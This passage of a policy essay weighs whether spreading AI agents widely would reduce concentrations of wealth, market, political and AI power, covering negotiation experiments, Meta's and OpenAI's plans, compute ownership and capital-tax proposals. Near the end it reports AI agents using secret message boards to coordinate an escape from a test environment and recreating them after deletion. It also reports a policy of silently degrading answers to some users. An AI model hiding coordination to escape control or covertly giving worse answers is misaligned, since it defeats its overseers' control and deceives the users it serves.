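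These models are now old, and newer ones behave more reliably, but a better model doesn't always win. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba over supply contracts in which only the buyer knew how much demand there would be. The cheapest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the best ones. If free versions are at least as good as those mid-range models, their users would probably avoid the worst deals.

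Free users might still get a smaller share of the gains from each deal. When two models from the same company made a deal, the more capable one got a larger share, and switching which of them was the seller shifted about 17% of the gains between them. Capability mattered less between models from different companies. Alibaba's best model was highly capable but kept only 27% of the gains when selling to other companies' best models, while Google's kept 48%.

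Liang and Xu could attribute part of the variation in how the two sides split the gains to the experiment's design, and 90% of that part came from how patient the researchers told the agents to be. A person who needs cash this week usually has to accept a low price for her car. Her agent could bargain as though she had months to wait, which costs nothing to set up. But if the deal took a month, she would still be short of cash, and a buyer's agent might not believe she could wait.

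The user's own skill can matter too. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for AI agents that negotiated for them. The results were, if anything, more unequal than when people negotiated directly, and they depended on who had written the instructions. Imas and colleagues suggest that skill at instructing AI, which they call "machine fluency", could become a new source of inequality. In Project Deal, by contrast, whether people asked for friendly or aggressive bargaining made no significant difference. One possible reason is that Claude interviewed people about what they wanted, so they didn't have to write good instructions themselves. If so, better software could remove much of this inequality.

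People who rely on AI may be at a disadvantage even when the AI is good. In the experiment in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players labelled as human earned about £0.16 more per round than players labelled as AI agents, and £0.15 more than players labelled as AI agents acting for a person. Other players also made lower first offers to opponents they took to be AI. So someone who can afford a human negotiator might do better than someone who uses an equally skilled AI.

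*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reviews two proposed remedies for inequality between agents. Governments or companies could guarantee everybody a basic agent, or agents could carry credentials so that they deal only with others of similar ability. Credentials might work in a marketplace with many traders, but they wouldn't help a tenant, who can't choose which landlord to argue with. The paper also notes that agents could weaken online platforms' hold over their users, and it leaves open whether inequality between agents would be worse than existing kinds.

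### Equal AI with unequal assets

Even if everyone had the same AI, the obstacles in the earlier cases would remain. Tenants in Memphis gained much less from a lawyer once there was no fund to pay their rent. Very poor women in Bangladesh mostly slipped back into poverty unless their assets were worth slightly more than a cow. Mobile phones in Kerala mainly helped people with a share in a boat. When scanners are scarce, their owners can keep the money a clinic saves on radiologists.

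For business, Zuckerberg's answer is that people are starting to be able to carry out their ideas without raising money or building a large team, and he expects small groups to run companies of significant size. This is plausible for software, where a person who once needed $200,000 to hire programmers may now need only an AI subscription. It is much less plausible for a farm or a restaurant, where most of the money goes to land, equipment and stock.

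Even in software, lower costs help a developer's competitors too. If a thousand people can build the same budgeting app in a weekend, none of them can charge much for it. Users benefit, but most of the profit may go to a company that already has millions of customers, or billions like Meta, and can add the feature to its own app.

### The company that supplies the AI

Several critics argue that distributing AI makes the distributor more powerful. Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, accept that personal AI could make individuals more capable but argue that it could also strengthen Meta, especially if people and governments come to depend on it. In 2015 Zuckerberg defended a plan to subsidise Facebook access in developing countries as a way to give everyone information and tools. Trajano and Luyt argue that Facebook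 itself gained the most. They also connect its rapid growth with weak moderation of hate speech in Myanmar and of election disinformation in the Philippines.

The Facebook comparison is more a reason for suspicion than a prediction, since an assistant that answers one person differs from a network that spreads posts to millions. But users depend on the company in both cases. A company that supplies billions of personal agents decides how good the free version is, what the agents refuse to do and what happens to users who can't pay.

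OpenAI attracts the same criticism. Altman contrasts power held by a few companies with access to AI for everyone. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he leaves out a third possibility, a market with many competing providers. OpenAI could therefore remain a central provider while describing itself as a force for decentralisation.

Computing power is another source of control. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, argues that superintelligence can't be available to everyone if a few companies monopolise the hardware that runs it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to a report she cites, and Meta is trying to catch up with them. Zuckerberg mainly wants companies to build more computing power, as long as they devote most of it to people's own goals. He doesn't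 propose that anyone other than the companies own it.

Zuckerberg offers three limits on Meta's power. The first is a private mode in which Meta can't see what a user's agent knows, much as it can't read encrypted WhatsApp messages. This would protect users from surveillance, but not from price rises or a worse free version.

Meta will also let people download a model called Muse Glimmer and a version of another, Muse Spark 1.2, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). This goes further, because Meta can't withdraw or change a model that is running on someone else's computer. But Sharp and colleagues note that once the model is free, computing power and engineering skill become the limits. A hospital could run its own copy, while most individuals would still rent one from a company with a data centre.

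Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for new models and check whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg says he shouldn't be the only person making such decisions. But his shares give him control of the company, so he can replace directors who disagree with him. The arrangement also covers only safety, not prices or who gets the most computing power.

Defenders of open access want to go further than Meta. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, worries that a few private companies increasingly decide who can do advanced AI research. His example is an Anthropic policy under which its AI could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after complaints, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make.

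Konwinski doesn't think that publishing models is enough, because training a leading model costs billions of dollars. He wants universities, companies, governments and charities to build a shared research centre with its own large supply of computing power. He compares this with the early internet, where researchers chose open standards that no single company owned. The comparison is imperfect because chips cost money, while a standard can be copied for free. Konwinski concedes that such a centre could never match the largest private labs' budgets.

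### Dangers that wide access doesn't cancel

In a court case, one side's AI offsets the other's, but some dangers don't work this way. If one person in a million would use AI to help make a deadly virus, giving the same AI to everybody else doesn't stop that person, and a vaccine may come too late for many people.

Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, makes this objection in his reply to Zuckerberg. He agrees that concentrated power over AI is frightening, but says Zuckerberg never explains how more access would deal with an engineered pandemic or a catastrophic cyberattack. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of Meta, but that doesn't determine whether the objection is right.

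Zuckerberg responds to concerns about biological weapons by arguing that criminals could already make harmful substances and rarely have. He would control dangerous materials more tightly, speed up the approval of new treatments and change course if harmful examples appeared. Waiting for examples may be reasonable for small attacks, which leave time to learn, but the first engineered pandemic could itself be a disaster. His case is stronger on cyberattacks, because defenders can use the same AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. He also wants labs to give governments early versions of new models so that they can repair critical systems first.

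This part of his plan departs from equal access. He says that those who keep criminals in check must always have more power and resources, and he would accept the government temporarily having an advantage in using advanced systems. Most people would probably agree. But a state with stronger AI than its citizens could also use it to spy on them, so his safety plan relies on the courts, elections and laws that limit governments today.

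Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same dangers. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, said Meta's path would replace and disempower people and called on governments to pause advanced AI development. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post by an AI safety researcher, rejects the idea that only the government and a few labs should have advanced AI, arguing that governments have often used real threats to take away people's freedoms. But the author also fears that the few organisations able to afford the largest systems could capture all the economic value those systems create.

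Konwinski also takes the dangers seriously and doesn't favour openness regardless of the consequences. He argues that safety improves when many skilled people can look for mistakes, as it did in aviation and medicine. This supports letting thousands of researchers study powerful models, which is different from letting billions of people use them without restrictions.

### Wealth, markets, politics and control of AI

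Power can be concentrated through wealth, markets, politics or control over AI itself. Wide access to AI could reduce one of these kinds of concentration without affecting another.

The evidence is strongest on wealth. Cheaper expertise has raised some people's earnings and helped others avoid losses, but what they could do with that expertise often depended on their assets.

The evidence on market power, meaning a company's ability to set prices or keep rivals out, is indirect. The bargaining experiments show how much a weaker agent can lose in a single deal, but not whether a company with stronger agents would come to dominate its industry. Sharp and colleagues describe how that could happen. A large firm's data could improve its agents, which would attract more customers and so more data. Falling prices and widely available agents could also have the opposite effect, by letting a new firm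 do with a few people what once took hundreds. No study here follows an industry long enough to tell which effect is stronger.

None of the trials measure political influence either. Sharp and colleagues expect agents to help citizens' groups draft policy proposals and run campaigns, but also to let rich organisations flood public consultations. Money already buys influence that a chatbot can't match. Meta plans to spend $65 million in 2026 through political committees that oppose state AI laws, according to New York Times reporting cited by Platformer.

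Meta's data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana, shows another limit. Zuckerberg presents the project as a model for sharing gains with local people and says its tax revenue paid for $50,000 teacher bonuses. According to the same reporting, officials and companies agreed to the project under dozens of non-disclosure agreements, with up to $10 billion in sales-tax breaks, and held no public meeting before announcing it. An AI adviser could have helped residents understand the terms and object to them, but only if residents had been able to see them.

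Wide access to AI may have less effect on control of AI systems than on any other form of power. In August, Newton wrote that OpenAI agents had used secret message boards to coordinate an escape from a test environment. When OpenAI deleted the boards, the agents recreated them. If a developer can't reliably control its AI, giving every customer a copy doesn't put people in charge of it.

Zuckerberg worries about a harder version of this problem, in which an AI that improves itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same computing power. If the world's computing power is counted as 100 units, a system with 2 of them would then have the equivalent of 200, against 98 for everyone else, and would outmatch billions of personal agents.

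His solution is for several labs to reach this stage at about the same time and for companies to devote most of their computing power to people's own goals. Both would depend on the decisions of a few companies, which is the situation that distributing AI was supposed to prevent. OpenAI's proposals for democratic decisions and international coordination address this problem more directly, although OpenAI doesn't explain in its statements who would have the authority to overrule it.

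### Public wealth funds and taxes on capital

If advantage comes from assets, a more direct remedy is to spread the assets or the income from them. Zuckerberg promises a $1 billion fund for communities where Meta builds data centres, a tenth of the largest estimate of tax breaks for the Louisiana project alone. The public wealth funds in OpenAI's agenda could be much larger, but the agenda mentions them only briefly. Economists have worked out more detailed versions.

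*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares these policies in a simple model of the economy. Production needs both physical capital, such as chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. If some essential thinking still needs people, workers become scarce relative to machines and keep a substantial share of income, and inequality rises at first, then falls back towards its earlier level. If AI can do all the thinking, thinking becomes plentiful, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the chips and robots. The case for spreading ownership is therefore much stronger if AI can eventually replace people completely.

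Universal basic capital would give everybody a stake in companies, for instance through a public fund. In the earlier example, AI raises the value of American shares by $1 trillion, so a household in the poorer half of the country gains about $160 and one in the richest 1% gains about $370,000. If a public fund had first taken over a tenth of everyone's shares, its gain would be about $740 per household. The poorer household would then gain about $880 in all, and the richer one about $334,000. This helps the poorer household far more than a cheaper AI subscription could, but it leaves most of the gap in place.

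Growiec and colleagues say that people must not be able to sell their stakes, or ownership would soon become concentrated again. A family facing eviction would sell its stake to someone with money to spare. But a stake that can't be sold also can't be used to pay a deposit on a house or buy a cow, and the Bangladeshi households needed a lump sum.

Governments could instead tax capital and share the revenue equally as a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. In the model, this can distribute income as equally as shared ownership does. But a few people would still own the capital, so they would have a reason to hide it, move it abroad or lobby for smaller payments. Growiec and colleagues admit that this last prediction is speculative, but it fits what companies already spend on politics.

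Other taxes have different weaknesses:

- A tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, raises money from something that is becoming cheaper, so in the model it eventually does almost nothing to reduce inequality.
- Land can't move abroad, and data centres need it. But income from natural resources has long been less than 5% of the total.
- A tax on spending does less harm to investment, but poorer people spend a larger share of their income, so it narrows gaps less than a tax on capital.
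- Governments could auction a limited number of permits to build chips and robots and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would find this harder to evade because they would pay before building, but countries would have to agree on a limit and enforce it.

The most common objection to taxing capital is that it would move abroad. If one country taxes data centres heavily, companies can build the next ones elsewhere, so most of these proposals work much better if countries cooperate. One way around this is to base a company's contribution to a public fund on its sales in the country, since it can move its servers more easily than its customers.

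Taxes can also shrink what there is to share, as the 15% tax on capital did in the International Monetary Fund's model of Britain. Universal basic capital may do less damage, because a fund that already owns shares doesn't need a high tax rate on new investment. But if the government acquires those shares by taking them from investors, those who expect it to take another tenth later may invest less now.

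Owning shares also doesn't guarantee a say in what a company does. If a public fund bought a tenth of Meta on the same terms as other investors, citizens would receive a tenth of the profits, but Zuckerberg would still control the company. If the fund's shares did carry influence, politicians might want to use it, and an elected government would gain power over companies whose AI its police and armed forces depend on.
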